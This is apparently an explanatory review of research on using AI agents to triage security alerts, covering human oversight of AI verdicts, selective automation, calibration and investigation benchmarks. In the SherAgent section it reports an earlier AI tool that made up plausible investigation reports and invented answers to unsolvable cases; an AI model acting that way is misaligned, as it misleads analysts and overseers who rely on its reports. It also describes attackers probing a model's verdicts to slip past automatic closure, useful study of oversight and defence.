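The group with evidence on request, which came closest to Miller's proposal, had the worst average score, close to the 0.25 a person would get by answering 50% every time. But the differences in accuracy were small enough to be due to chance, and scores based on four estimates per person are noisy. The differences in time were clearer, and everyone who received evidence was slower than those who got only a recommendation or no help.

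Kornowicz attributes the result partly to superficial use of the evidence, but 57 of the 91 people who had to request the evidence opened both sides for all four estimates. Most clicked the two buttons within a few seconds of each other, which might mean they were comparing the two sides or skimming. When describing how they decided, they mentioned 1.6 facts on average, compared with 3.1 among people with no AI. They may have left some of their thinking to the AI even though it gave no verdict.

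The AI in this experiment could also give people only limited help. It scored 0.178 on its own, and 44% of the people who worked without it did better. An agent that has read thousands of log entries has far more information about a case than the analyst does, so its evidence could be much more useful than a chart showing that people with university degrees tend to have higher incomes.

Explaining the verdict so that people can check the reasoning may not help. The group given both a verdict and an explanation did no better than people working alone. Explanations may also persuade people rather than inform them. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) asked 228 evaluators to screen 48 entries to an innovation challenge. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendations, and some saw recommendations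 with written reasons. The reasons made evaluators more likely to follow the AI but didn't improve their choices. Both groups with AI still chose better than the evaluators who worked alone, so the experiment is stronger evidence against adding explanations than against showing recommendations.

### How much evidence people demand

Two analysts can be equally accurate but make different mistakes, for example if one escalates anything odd and the other waits for proof. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked for such differences using two measures from signal detection theory. Sensitivity (d') is how well a person can tell cases where the right answer is yes from cases where it is no. The criterion (c) is how much evidence the person needs before saying yes.

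Both measures use the hit rate H, the share of real cases to which the person says yes, and the false alarm rate F, the share of other cases to which the person says yes. The function Z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1.

d' = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

For example, a tool that flags 90% of malicious alerts and 5% of harmless ones has a d' of 2.9 and a c of about 0.2. A stricter version might flag 81% of malicious alerts and 2% of harmless ones. Its d' is still 2.9, because it is no better or worse at telling malicious alerts from harmless ones, but its c has risen to about 0.6, which means fewer false alarms and more missed attacks.

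Benk and Miller gave word puzzles to 290 people in Britain. Each puzzle had 16 words, some of them misleading, and participants had to say whether a given theme was present. They did ten practice puzzles with feedback, then ten without. Some people worked alone, and others had help from GPT-4 outputs that the researchers had selected to be right 70% of the time. Those with help got a recommendation, a recommendation with an explanation, a recommendation with tools for exploring other readings, or the tools without a recommendation.

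The groups didn't differ significantly in accuracy or d'. All three groups that saw recommendations had a lower criterion (c) than people working alone, by 0.19 to 0.34, meaning they needed less evidence to say that a theme was present. The drop was largest when an explanation came with the recommendation. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation had a c close to that of people working alone, but they took 48.5 seconds per puzzle on average, compared with 28.9 for people who got only a recommendation.

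Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias" and argue that people who oversee an AI should keep a stable standard of evidence. But people should keep their standard only if it was a good one, and people working alone were already very cautious, with a c of about 1.16. At that level, a person with a d' of 1 would spot about 25% of the themes and raise false alarms on 5% of the puzzles without one. Lowering c by 0.34 would raise those figures to 37% and 9%. If the themes were attacks, many SOCs would welcome the change.

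In a SOC, the shift might also go the other way. Most alerts are harmless, so an AI that proposes verdicts will mostly propose dismissal, and analysts who get used to this might demand more evidence before they call anything an attack. That would be dangerous, but we can't learn from the puzzles whether it happens.

These studies also provide little evidence about experts. Benk and Miller conclude that expertise gives no protection, because people who knew more about the task shifted their criterion as much as anyone. But their participants were members of the public doing word puzzles, and knowing a lot about word puzzles is quite different from having investigated suspicious logins for years. Le and colleagues and Kornowicz also tested members of the public. The difference in time may matter more in practice. The nine analyst shifts needed to review every alert at one minute each would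 become 15 if reviews took longer by the same proportion.

### What analysts ask for

The best evidence about security analysts comes from their queries to GPT-4. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examines 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts worked at eSentire, a company that monitors its customers' systems for attacks. Researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, worked with the company to classify the queries.

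Analysts asked about computer commands in 31% of queries, the largest group, often just to learn what a command did. They asked for help with writing, such as improving a report, in 22% and about code in 11%. They asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only about 4%. Singh and colleagues infer that most analysts prefer to understand the evidence and decide for themselves, and recommend that AI tools for investigations show evidence first and leave out the verdict.

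That inference is weak, mainly because this GPT-4 had no access to the SOC's systems or the internet. Company policy also barred analysts from giving it confidential data. It couldn't look up an account's earlier logins or check a calendar, so analysts had little reason to ask it whether the account was stolen, though they might still ask what a strange command does. Analysts may want different things from an agent that can search the logs.

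The total behind the 4% figure also includes queries where asking for a verdict would make no sense, such as requests to make a paragraph sound more polite. Among the 950 queries about commands, where a verdict would make more sense, the share was even lower, at 3%, which helps Singh and colleagues' case. But analysts may have received opinions without asking for them. GPT-4's explanations of commands often pointed out suspicious behaviour and described the risks. An analyst who has just read that a command tries to log in without a password has little need to ask whether it is suspicious.

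The analysts had volunteered, and one sent about 600 of the queries. The ranking of the most common tasks stayed the same when the researchers left that person out, so the general findings about what analysts used GPT-4 for are probably sound. Some analysts may have learned not to ask for verdicts because the answers were poor. One stopped using the system after two wrong answers in a row, the second a misclassification.

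Singh and colleagues didn't measure the speed of the investigations or the accuracy of the verdicts, so even a strong preference for evidence wouldn't show that analysts work better with it. Preferences may also change when analysts are offered a verdict. Banstola and colleagues' AI companion drafted full reports, and the university analysts who tested it seldom asked it for more evidence.

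## The case for letting the AI settle some cases alone

Supporters of selective automation want the AI to classify the cases in which its confidence is high and leave the rest to people. Analysts would then no longer have to look at every case, as they do when the AI only proposes a verdict or lays out the evidence. Dropzone AI's agent worked this way when it closed the Denver alert, and Microsoft's software closes some reported emails that it classifies as harmless. *CORTEX* (2025) describes another system, AACT, which closes harmless alerts and escalates critical ones based on what it has learned from analysts' past decisions.

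Letting the AI settle some cases alone saves time. It can also prevent mistakes, because people who see a good AI's assessment sometimes do worse than the AI would have done alone. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) works out when this happens and tests the result.

### When a person improves on the AI

The model covers cases with two possible answers, such as whether a statement is true or false. The AI gives each statement a probability *x* of being true. The model assumes *x* is calibrated, so that 80% of statements rated 0.8 are true. An AI working alone calls a statement true if *x* is above 0.5 and false if it is below, so its chance of being right is *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. That chance is 80% at *x* = 0.8 and 90% at *x* = 0.1.

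Now suppose that a person sees *x*, does some research and decides. V(*x*) is the share of these decisions that are correct. Whoever designs the system can compare the two at each value of *x*:

best accuracy at *x* = max { V(*x*), *x*, 1 − *x* }

Wherever V(*x*) is below the larger of *x* and 1 − *x*, the AI should decide alone. Everywhere else, the person should decide.

A person who reasoned perfectly would never do worse than the AI, since they could accept its answer whenever their own research added nothing. Real people may trust their own hunches too much, distrust the AI, or stop trying once it appears confident. V(*x*) captures the combined effect of these failings, so the designer can measure that effect without knowing which of them caused it.

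After measuring V(*x*), the designer can also predict the results of untried arrangements, assuming that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. For example, people who see 0.7 must be equally accurate whether the AI rated all of those statements at 0.7 or half at 0.5 and half at 0.9.

### Fact-checking with GPT-4o

In July 2024, 1,501 American adults recruited online made 45,030 judgements about statements based on Wikipedia. About 65% of the statements were true. Participants earned a bonus for each correct answer and could search the web, while the AI, GPT-4o, could not. The researchers calculated how strongly GPT-4o favoured answering "true" over "false" and calibrated the result against the known answers.

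Participants saw the AI's probability for every statement and were right 73.5% of the time. GPT-4o alone would have scored 73.3%, but people and the AI did well on different statements. When the AI's probability was 0.5, its answer would have been no better than chance, and people were right 62% of the time. When the probability was below 0.33 or above 0.69, people did worse than if they had followed the AI.

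Most of that shortfall came from overconfidence. Of the statements that participants rated as certainly false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting people's overconfidence in their own findings would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while getting them to weight the AI's number correctly would add only 0.1. People also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI was completely uncertain, but this seems to have done only modest harm.

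In September 2024, 2,000 new participants tried five arrangements, judging eight statements under each. For statements the AI settled alone, the researchers calculated accuracy from the AI's calibrated probabilities and counted no human time.

| Who decides | What people see | Accuracy | Human seconds per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI if confident, otherwise people | The AI's probability | 74.9% | 20 |
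| AI if confident, otherwise people | Only the share of these statements that are true | 74.7% | 16 |
| People | One of three probabilities, like a traffic light | 72.5% | 45 |
| People | The AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 |
| People | Only the share of all statements that are true | 68.9% | 48 |

Letting the AI settle the cases it was confident about raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points and more than halved the human time, compared with showing people the AI's probability and letting them decide every case. This division of work was also 1.6 points more accurate than the AI alone, so the people were useful. But when people had the final say on every statement, they scored a point below the AI alone, which suggests that a person's approval does not always make a verdict safer.

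Once the AI had settled the confident cases, showing people its probability for the others made almost no difference. The gap between 74.9% and 74.7% could easily be chance. This makes sense, because a probability from an unsure AI carries little information. It also suggests that selective automation could work well alongside showing analysts evidence without a verdict. A SOC could let the AI close the clear cases and show analysts only the evidence on the unclear ones, where the AI's verdict is least useful.

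The predictions from the first experiment came within 1.6 percentage points of the results for all five arrangements. The largest error was for people working without the AI's probabilities, who did better than predicted. This is probably because statements that are easy for the AI are also somewhat easier for people, contrary to the model's main assumption.

### A stronger AI

GPT-4o is now an old model, so Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model as of mid-2026. They combined its probabilities for 5,000 of the statements with the V(*x*) they had measured in 2024. With web access, Sol gets 86.4% right on its own. Handing people the 13.9% of statements on which they should do better than Sol would raise accuracy to only 86.7%. Letting people decide every case after seeing Sol's probability would lower accuracy to 83.0%.

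Even the small gain may overstate what people add. In 2024 they could search the web and the AI couldn't, so they had something to add when it was unsure. If Sol has searched the web and is still unsure, a person's search will probably turn up little more. Sol may also be better than its score indicates. The researchers checked 20 of its apparent errors and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12.

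If the same holds in a SOC, an analyst's review will help most when they know something the AI can't look up, such as an unrecorded server move last night. When the analyst would only reread logs the AI has already read, review may add little or even do harm.

### When a miss costs more than a review

The fact-checking experiment counted every error equally, which wouldn't suit a SOC, but the method allows for other goals. The following rule is a simple illustration with made-up costs, not one from Agarwal and colleagues.

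Let *p* be the probability that an alert is malicious and *r* the analyst's recall. Dismissing the alert without review costs, on average, *p* times the cost of a missed attack. Reviewing it costs the analyst's time, plus *p* × (1 − *r*) times the cost of a missed attack, since analysts miss some attacks too. Dismissing without review is therefore cheaper when:

*p* × *r* × cost of a miss < cost of a review

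If a miss costs 10,000, a review costs 20 and *r* is 0.8, the threshold is 20 ÷ (0.8 × 10,000), which is 0.25%, or one malicious alert in 400.

That is much stricter than the rule in the fact-checking experiment, where the AI took over once it put the chance of "true" below 33%. The accountant's alert would not qualify, because even after the assistant found the Lisbon conference on her calendar, the probability of theft was about 0.6%. At that probability, a review would still prevent an average loss of nearly 50, more than twice what it costs.

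The threshold depends heavily on the cost of a missed attack, which few organisations know. If a miss costs a million, the threshold falls to one alert in 40,000. The analyst's pay also understates the cost of a review. In a SOC that can't review everything, time spent on one alert is taken from another, and that loss grows with the backlog.

Recall makes less difference within the usual range. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that investigate security incidents, cites operational data suggesting that experienced analysts catch 85–90% of real attacks under time pressure. Raising the assumed recall from 80% to 90% lowers the threshold only to 0.22%. But the threshold should depend on the share of attacks analysts would catch among the alerts that the AI classifies as harmless, and those attacks are probably harder to spot. If analysts would catch only 20% of them, the threshold rises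 to 1%. The rule therefore implies that the AI should close more alerts alone when reviewers are worse, though a SOC in that position might do better to improve its reviews.

Under these costs, most alerts wouldn't be worth reviewing. At the 0.01% rate of successful attacks that Yang and colleagues measured, reviewing a randomly chosen alert costs 20 and prevents an average loss of 0.80. The hard part is finding the few alerts well above the threshold.

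The AI could also act alone when it is sure that something is an attack, for example by locking the accountant's account. A mistake would give her a frustrating morning in Lisbon, but someone could undo it, unlike a data theft. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested automatic responses in a simulated company. They contained attacks after a median of 8.9 minutes, versus 28.7 minutes when a person reviewed every alert. But they contained only 17 attacks, versus 32 with human review, and two of the 16 automatic actions a day hit harmless activity. Canale concludes that automatic action suits a narrow set of cases in which the AI is confident and a mistake would do little damage.

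### Attacks the AI hasn't seen

Knowing how often the AI's dismissals are wrong may be enough to apply the cost rule, even if the AI doesn't state a precise probability. The agent in *SIR-Bench* caught 97.1% of 475 real attacks and correctly dismissed 73.4% of 319 false alarms. If it did equally well in a SOC where 2% of alerts are malicious, about 0.08% of the alerts it dismissed would be attacks, well below the illustrative threshold of 0.25%. That share would stay below the threshold as long as fewer than about 6% of alerts were malicious.

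This is a strong argument for automation, but it depends on the agent's recall staying high. If recall fell to 50% on a new kind of attack that made up 2% of alerts, about 1.4% of the dismissals would be wrong, and the SOC wouldn't know that those cases needed review.

Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026), in *Escalate or Close*, tested how models handle unfamiliar attacks on websites. A fast model either closed each web request as harmless or escalated it. The researchers left one family of attacks at a time out of the training data, then included it in the test. ModernBERT, a small language model, did badly when the omitted family was attempts to reach files outside the permitted folders. Across ten training runs, it gave between 37% and 60% of these attacks less than a 5% chance of being malicious, on a scale that treats attacks and harmless requests as equally common. When it was trained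 on this family too, it escalated nearly all of the same requests.

Two commercial models, Jev and Clef, did much better. They return probabilities in answer to questions and need no training on an organisation's own data. When allowed to escalate 5% of harmless requests, both escalated at least 97.6% of the attacks in every family. But 5% of a busy website's traffic is far more than anyone could review. With a limit of 0.1%, Jev escalated 82–97% of the attacks in each family and Clef 68–91%. Their makers don't disclose the training data, so the models may have seen these attacks before. Jev did escalate all nine of the test attacks that exploited weaknesses published after its release, which is encouraging, but nine is a small sample.

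Attacks that resemble ordinary use were harder. Under one rule for closing requests, Jev closed 23% and Clef 47% of recent attacks that bypass a login check. Many of these requests contain nothing suspicious, and whether one is legitimate depends on what the application was doing at the time. The same problem arises when a thief uses the accountant's real password.

Models can make mistakes on unfamiliar computer systems as well as on unfamiliar attacks. Betthauser, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Lev-3B*, trained a small model at Cisco to spot abnormal activity in logs. Its probabilities were close to calibrated on the systems it had trained on. On logs from a storage system outside its training data, it confidently missed 2,105 anomalies and raised only 84 confident false alarms. Adjusting its probabilities with data from other sources removed almost all of those false alarms but left most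 of the misses. The anomalies weren't necessarily attacks, but the model mostly erred in the more dangerous direction, by classifying unfamiliar activity as normal.

Sending uncertain cases to a human reviewer doesn't fix this, because the model is sure of these errors. In *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026), a system accepted one model's confident verdicts and escalated the others. Even after calibration, it missed the study's preset error target, and the verdicts it accepted included mistakes about security. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) tested similar systems on prompt injection, which is text written to hijack an AI. The systems could keep missed attacks to 1% only by escalating a very high share of cases.

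Most of these models are small, and they judge a single input without investigating it. A frontier agent that searches for evidence should do better on unfamiliar attacks, but a SOC would need its own data to confirm that. Agarwal and colleagues call calibration a fairly weak requirement, because a designer who has past cases with known answers can correct the AI's probabilities. They had 41,969 statements, and both answers were common. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.25% of the alerts an AI closes are malicious, a SOC would have to check about 1,200 of them and find no attacks. If the people checking catch only 80% of attacks, the number to check rises to about 1,500. A large SOC could check that many, but the result holds only until attackers change their methods.

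### Attackers who adapt

Attackers change their behaviour, so once they learn what an AI closes without review, they have a reason to imitate it. Fact-checking against Wikipedia doesn't have this problem, because the facts don't adapt to the checker.

In Canale's simulation, a company faced 26 types of attack, and Google's Gemini models judged the alerts. When the models could close any alert they rated harmless with at least 70% confidence, they removed about 90% of the false alarms. They also removed every alert for 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the earlier stages had detected, so an analyst would never have seen those attacks.

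Canale then limited what the model could close. Ordinary code sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts, and the model could close the others only if it stated a confidence of at least 90%. The system also used better detection rules and combined evidence about related accounts and devices. In three simulated runs, Gemini 4 cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day and missed none of the 25 attacks whose detection depended on it. It closed some alerts from real attacks, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open. In three new runs, it missed four of 23 attacks.

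The limit on risk probably helped more than the limit on confidence. Being 90% confident that an alert is harmless, taken literally, allows a 10% chance of an attack, 40 times the illustrative threshold. Smaller models that Canale trained for the job output 90% confidence for every answer, so the confidence limit had no effect on them.

Whether losing four attacks is acceptable depends on how common attacks are. If the model removed as many false alarms in the later runs as in the first three, the reviews saved over all six runs would be worth roughly 2,000 to 3,000 at the illustrative costs. Reviewing the alerts from the four lost attacks would have prevented losses of about 32,000, so by this measure the automation lost far more than it saved. But the simulation had about 49 attacks a day in a company of 200 people. If attacks were 20 times rarer and everything else stayed the same, the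 automation would save more than it lost.

Canale also tested an attacker who could see the model's verdict and try again. This attacker sometimes fooled even Gemini 4 when the model worked alone. The complete system missed none of the seven attacks tested this way. In two of them, Gemini 4 closed the alert the attacker was targeting, but each of those attacks had set off another alert that the attacker couldn't influence. Seven attacks are too few to be reassuring. Real attackers will seldom see a SOC's verdicts, but they can practise on a publicly available model.

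Automatic closure also hides the AI's mistakes. If no one reviews the closed alerts, no one learns which ones were attacks, and the SOC loses the data it needs to keep the AI calibrated. The damage can spread if the SOC uses those closures to tune its detection rules. Ndichu and colleagues warn that this kind of feedback can lead to "suppression drift", in which the filters gradually hide more than they should, and to blind spots that attackers control.

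A partial remedy is to send analysts a random sample of the alerts that the AI would have closed, mixed in with the others and without the AI's verdict. The sample must be random because attackers could learn to avoid any fixed rule for choosing it. The sample would also let whoever is responsible for the automatic closures estimate how many of the closed alerts were real attacks.

### From fact-checkers to analysts

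V(*x*) depends on the people and the task, and nobody seems to have measured it for security analysts. Professionals may well make different mistakes from the participants Agarwal and colleagues studied. The paper contrasts those participants with radiologists in an earlier study, who judged their own abilities well but gave the AI too little weight. Misjudging one's own ability and giving the AI too little weight can each leave a person less accurate than the AI alone, so automation might still be the better choice with professionals. If analysts instead followed the AI every time, V(*x*) would equal the AI's own accuracy, and their reviews would waste time without changing the results.

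The overlap between the AI's information and the analyst's also matters. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, point out that Agarwal and colleagues' main assumption typically fails when there is such overlap. They model people who count the same evidence twice because they treat the AI's opinion as independent confirmation when it rests on evidence they have already seen.

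In the model, even a weak AI helps people whose information overlaps little with its own. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes people's decisions worse, and only a better one helps. With a lot of overlap, AI help is never the best choice, and the person should decide alone until the AI is good enough to replace them. If AI keeps improving and people get no better at using it, automation eventually becomes the best choice at every level of overlap. This theoretical result depends on people continuing to count shared evidence twice, but it fits the fact-checking estimates, in which a better AI left people with less to add.

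People could get better at using AI. In an interview with MIT IDE, a research centre for the digital economy, Moehring suggests training them to combine probabilities from several sources. He also suggests building AI that focuses on information people aren't looking at, even if this makes it less accurate on its own. In a SOC, such an AI might search years of login records while the analyst phones the accountant.

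The fact-checking task also lacked the back-and-forth of an investigation. GPT-4o gave one probability from memory before the person started work, and the two never exchanged questions. An agent in a SOC can keep searching when it is unsure, instead of having to either close a case at 1% or hand it to an analyst. But the accuracy of its probability in any one case then depends on how well it searched, even if its probabilities are calibrated on average.

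## Does the AI gather the evidence a verdict needs?

All three ways of dividing the work depend on the AI finding the records that matter. If it never looks at the office door's badge records, an analyst who reviews its verdict or reads its evidence won't see them either. A test that supplies the relevant records can't show how well the AI would do in a SOC, where it has to find them.

### A test with live searches

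In October 2026, Tsegai and colleagues published ALERT-BENCH, a test in which the AI has to find its own evidence. They replayed public logs of a four-day attack on an organisation's network into Wazuh, a program that SOCs use to store and search logs and raise alerts. They sampled 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 of which came from the attack. For each alert, the AI could look up other alerts from the same rule or computer, search for activity involving a user or internet address, and count how often events occurred. It then had to escalate or dismiss the alert.

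The researchers used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, and compared five common ways of organising its work.

| Method | How it works | Searches allowed | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes a few searches, then answers | 3 | 40.4% |
| ReAct | Chooses each search in light of the last result | 5 | 51.6% |
| Self-Consistency | Runs ReAct three times and takes a majority vote | 15 | 54.2% |
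| Self-Refine | Investigates, criticises its own answer and revises it | 7 | 51.1% |
| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, writes and answers checking questions, then revises | 10 | 70.2% |

Direct-Prompt, the simplest method, did best but still missed two in five attacks. Chain-of-Verification processed more than six times as much text and missed 67 more attacks than Direct-Prompt.

The evidence was usually available. Of the 225 attack alerts, 199 (88%) were escalated by at least one of the five methods, compared with 134 by Direct-Prompt on its own. A SOC that ran all five methods and sent analysts every alert that any of them flagged would have caught those 199, but would also have sent analysts 143 false alarms.

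Direct-Prompt's dismissals alone can give too favorable an impression of the method. About 92% of the 1,112 alerts it dismissed were harmless, but dismissing every alert unread would have been right 82% of the time. If only 2% of alerts were malicious, instead of 18%, and the method missed the same share of attacks, 99.2% of its dismissals would be correct. The remaining 0.8% would still be more than three times the illustrative threshold of 0.25% for closing alerts without review.

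### When a search finds nothing

The methods often treated an empty search as proof that an alert was harmless. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search found something. The five methods missed 602 attacks in total, and in 211 of these the investigation had found no records.

A search may find no further evidence because it was too narrow. For example, an attacker's scanning tool may request thousands of different pages from a website, once each. A search for the page named in the alert will find only that one request, while a search for the attacker's internet address would find the whole scan.

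In ALERT-BENCH, a search that found no records provided almost no evidence that an alert should be dismissed. The five methods made 1,148 dismissals after finding no records, and 937 of them (82%) were correct. Dismissing every alert unread would also have been correct 82% of the time.

Attacks that leave few records may be harder to recognise, which would explain part of the pattern. But Direct-Prompt and ReAct both found records for 120 of the attack alerts, and they did about equally well on those, escalating 85 and 79 respectively. ReAct did worse overall largely because its searches more often found no records, and much less because of how it judged the records it did find.

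ALERT-BENCH also forced the AI to choose between escalating and dismissing. In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026) let four small models answer "uncertain" too. The alert read only "Suspicious behaviour". When the models saw just this and a short summary of network alerts, they never called a real attack malicious in 400 runs. GPT-5-mini always answered "uncertain" and Claude 3 Haiku nearly always did, but Gemma 3 called the attack harmless every time. Once the models could search the logs, which contained 286 failed logins to one account, they reached the right verdict in 81% to 100% of runs.

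An "uncertain" option is useful only if the AI sometimes reaches a verdict instead. GPT-5-mini recognised the attack in all 100 runs but answered "uncertain" in all 100 runs on harmless activity, so analysts would still have to check every false alarm. The experiment used one attack and one period of normal activity, so the runs show how consistent each model is but give little evidence of how it would handle other cases.

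An agent can also widen its search. *SherAgent* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent, built for a large internet company, that traces attacks back to the point where the intruder got in. In one case, Python had contacted a malicious address while running a script that someone had renamed from another file. The agent's first search didn't show where that file came from. It searched again without the file's extension, which also failed. It then searched the whole folder and found the archive that had contained the file and the program that had downloaded it.

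The company's existing AI tool for this job reported a high success rate, but when the researchers checked its work by hand in January 2026, they found that it had succeeded in 64.7% of cases. Most of the difference came from plausible reports that the tool had made up. On 175 cases that a person could solve, the old tool found the right entry point 61.1% of the time, and SherAgent found it 92.2% of the time. Replacing the old tool's language model with any of three others didn't improve it, so in this case the search procedure mattered more than the model.

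No search procedure can recover deleted logs, which accounted for 62% of SherAgent's errors. In such cases, the best an agent can do is report that the evidence is insufficient. On 25 cases that nobody could solve, the old tool invented an answer in 17 to 22, depending on the run, and SherAgent did so in two or three. The researchers picked those 25 because the old tool had already invented answers to them, so the comparison exaggerates the difference.

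SherAgent has since investigated 53,849 alerts at the company, and staff judged its findings correct in more than 96% of a sample of 980. This is unusually good evidence from real work, although finding how an intruder got in is a different task from deciding whether there was one.

### Second thoughts and short searches

In ALERT-BENCH, asking a model to check its own work made its verdicts worse. Self-Refine's review reversed 95 verdicts, correcting 16 and making 79 wrong. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. Both methods had F1 scores of about 0.67 before review, which fell to 0.55 for Self-Refine and 0.37 for Chain-of-Verification.

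The reviews were barely better than chance. More than 90% of the first verdicts were right, so reversing verdicts at random would make many more wrong than it corrected. About nine of 95 random reversals would be corrections, or about 15 of 157.

The two methods also erred in opposite directions. Self-Refine mostly turned dismissals into escalations, which raised its false alarms from 8 to 65. Chain-of-Verification turned 79 escalations into dismissals, and the number of attacks it caught fell from 121 to 67. In 74 of its 95 reversals, Self-Refine had found no new record and had only reinterpreted the same evidence.

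The methods also did not search harder before dismissing an alert than before escalating one. A dismissal should follow a longer search because it usually ends the investigation, and because ruling out an attack means looking in several places, while one clear sign of an attack may be enough to justify escalation. But the number of searches before the two decisions differed by at most 25%, and four of the five methods found fewer records before dismissing. ReAct averaged 0.92 successful searches before a dismissal and 1.24 before an escalation. Some of this gap could exist because harmless events may leave fewer related records, but none of the methods required a fuller search before closing a case.

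### AIDA

Tsegai and colleagues designed the AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis) system to correct these failures. Its four roles share a ledger they can add to but not rewrite.

The Strategist plans the investigation. It can request up to five searches in a round, and then must commit to a verdict that cites entries in the ledger. Its instructions describe dismissal as the riskier decision and tell it to try other search terms, time periods and identifiers when a search finds little.

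The Executor runs the searches. It is ordinary code with no language model, and it records whether each search found something, found nothing or failed to run.

The Adversary looks for faults in the Strategist's verdict. It receives the verdict and the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning, which might influence its assessment. It can point to evidence that contradicts the verdict or identify missing evidence that might change the verdict, but it can't run searches.

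The Judge reads the verdict, the challenge and the evidence, and either makes the final decision or asks for another round, up to a limit of three. It can escalate a case only with concrete evidence of an attack, and can dismiss one only with positive evidence of an innocent explanation or after a search complete enough to justify closing it.

One alert concerned an account that had logged in to its email seven times in three minutes from a single address inside the network. The Strategist proposed, with 95% confidence, that this was an attack, because a person wouldn't log in so often. The Adversary objected that an email program reconnecting would look the same, and that the ledger contained no failed logins and no logins from outside the network. The Judge correctly dismissed the alert as harmless.

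On the same 1,247 alerts, again with GPT-4.1, AIDA had an F1 score of 0.958. It missed seven of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and escalated 18.4% of all alerts. A perfect system would have escalated 18.0%, the share that came from the attack. AIDA made an average of 4.8 searches before dismissing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one, and it had at least one record for every attack alert before reaching a verdict. Each investigation took about 13 seconds and cost 11 cents, compared with two cents for Direct-Prompt. For the 4,330 alerts a day in TechSpective's survey, AIDA would cost about $470 a day.

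If AIDA did as well where 2% of alerts were malicious, about 63% of its escalations would be real attacks and fewer than 0.1% of its dismissals would be wrong. Under the illustrative costs, that would be good enough for AIDA to close alerts on its own.

### How much of AIDA's success will carry over

The argument between AIDA's agents probably isn't why it caught the extra attacks. The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time correctly cancelling a false alarm. It never reversed the Strategist's dismissal of a real attack, and with GPT-4.1 it never started a second round. On a subset of 300 alerts, the Strategist working without the Adversary and Judge caught the same share of attacks as the full system, 92.6%. Its F1 score was 0.917, compared with 0.952 for the full system, a difference that could be due to chance, and it processed less than a fifth as much text.

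Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the Strategist's instructions and search method. According to those instructions, an alert may be the only sign of network scanning, so finding no related events doesn't mean the alert is harmless. This is good advice, but it suits the test unusually well, because nearly all the attack alerts came from scanning. The researchers had also adjusted the instructions using 170 other alerts from the same scenario. Giving Direct-Prompt the same instructions would show how much the four roles add.

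ALERT-BENCH may also be easier than it looks. Two detection rules, both for web requests that a server had answered with an error, produced 220 of the attack alerts and no harmless ones. A SOC that escalated those two kinds of alert and dismissed everything else would have had an F1 score of about 0.99, better than AIDA's, without running any searches. Nobody could have known this in advance, and in many organisations broken links trigger such rules all day. Still, the test provides little evidence about how well a system detects attacks that resemble ordinary activity. Only five attack alerts came from anything other than scanning a website, and AIDA missed four of them, including one from an attacker gaining administrator rights.

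AIDA's results on a second scenario are somewhat reassuring. The scenario, an attack that included password cracking and data theft, had 337 alerts, of which 20 were malicious. AIDA caught 19 and raised two false alarms, although with so few malicious alerts its true recall could be anywhere from about 76% to 99%. It dismissed the other malicious alert after searching for a single web page from a scan and finding only the original alert. The Adversary and the Judge both accepted the dismissal, so AIDA can still make the empty-search mistake it was meant to prevent. The researchers didn't run the other five methods on this scenario.

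AIDA's results also depend on the model it uses. On the 300 alerts, it did as well with Qwen3.5 9B, a small open model, as with GPT-4.1. With Llama 3.1 8B, an older model of similar size, it caught fewer than one attack in ten. No people took part in any of these tests, so we also don't know whether the ledger would help an analyst notice the remaining errors.

### Reconstructing the whole attack

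After deciding that the accountant's account was stolen, the SOC still has to find out what the thief read, which other accounts are affected and how the theft happened. Amouyal, Glick and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LEGION* at the security vendor Legion Security. They simulated companies with hundreds of thousands of recorded events and inserted 74 kinds of attack. They also added harmless activity that looks suspicious, such as travelling employees logging in from a foreign address and an unknown device.

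Agents of five designs found most of the signs of each attack, such as the internet addresses the attacker used (recall was 0.82 to 0.88). But roughly a third of the signs they reported had nothing to do with the attack (precision was 0.61 to 0.72). In the accountant's case, an agent like this might correctly report a theft but list her hotel's internet address as the thief's.

These agents included too much, whereas those in ALERT-BENCH dismissed too much. A likely reason is that every LEGION case contained an attack, and the alert included an instruction to investigate its full extent. An agent with those instructions has little reason to conclude that something is harmless. If so, the wording of the task may influence a verdict as much as the evidence does. A SOC could test this by giving an agent the same alerts with different instructions.

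*ProvAgent* (Yan, An and colleagues, 2026) uses explicit hypotheses to find missing parts of an attack. Conventional software first raises alerts about programs that depart from their usual behaviour, such as a web server that starts searching through files. An agent called the Leader then tries to arrange the findings into a complete attack and proposes hypotheses that a search could refute. If an intruder moved from one computer to another, for instance, the Leader may propose that they stole a password in between. Other agents look for evidence of the theft and compare what they find with records of normal behaviour.

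The researchers tried this on five attacks from a 2018 exercise run by DARPA, the American military's research agency. The first alerts contained 14 of the 49 known signs of attack. By the end of the investigation, the agents had found 33 with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 40 with GPT-5.2, an average increase of 160.7%. The data and official descriptions of these attacks have been public for years, so the models may have learned about them in training.

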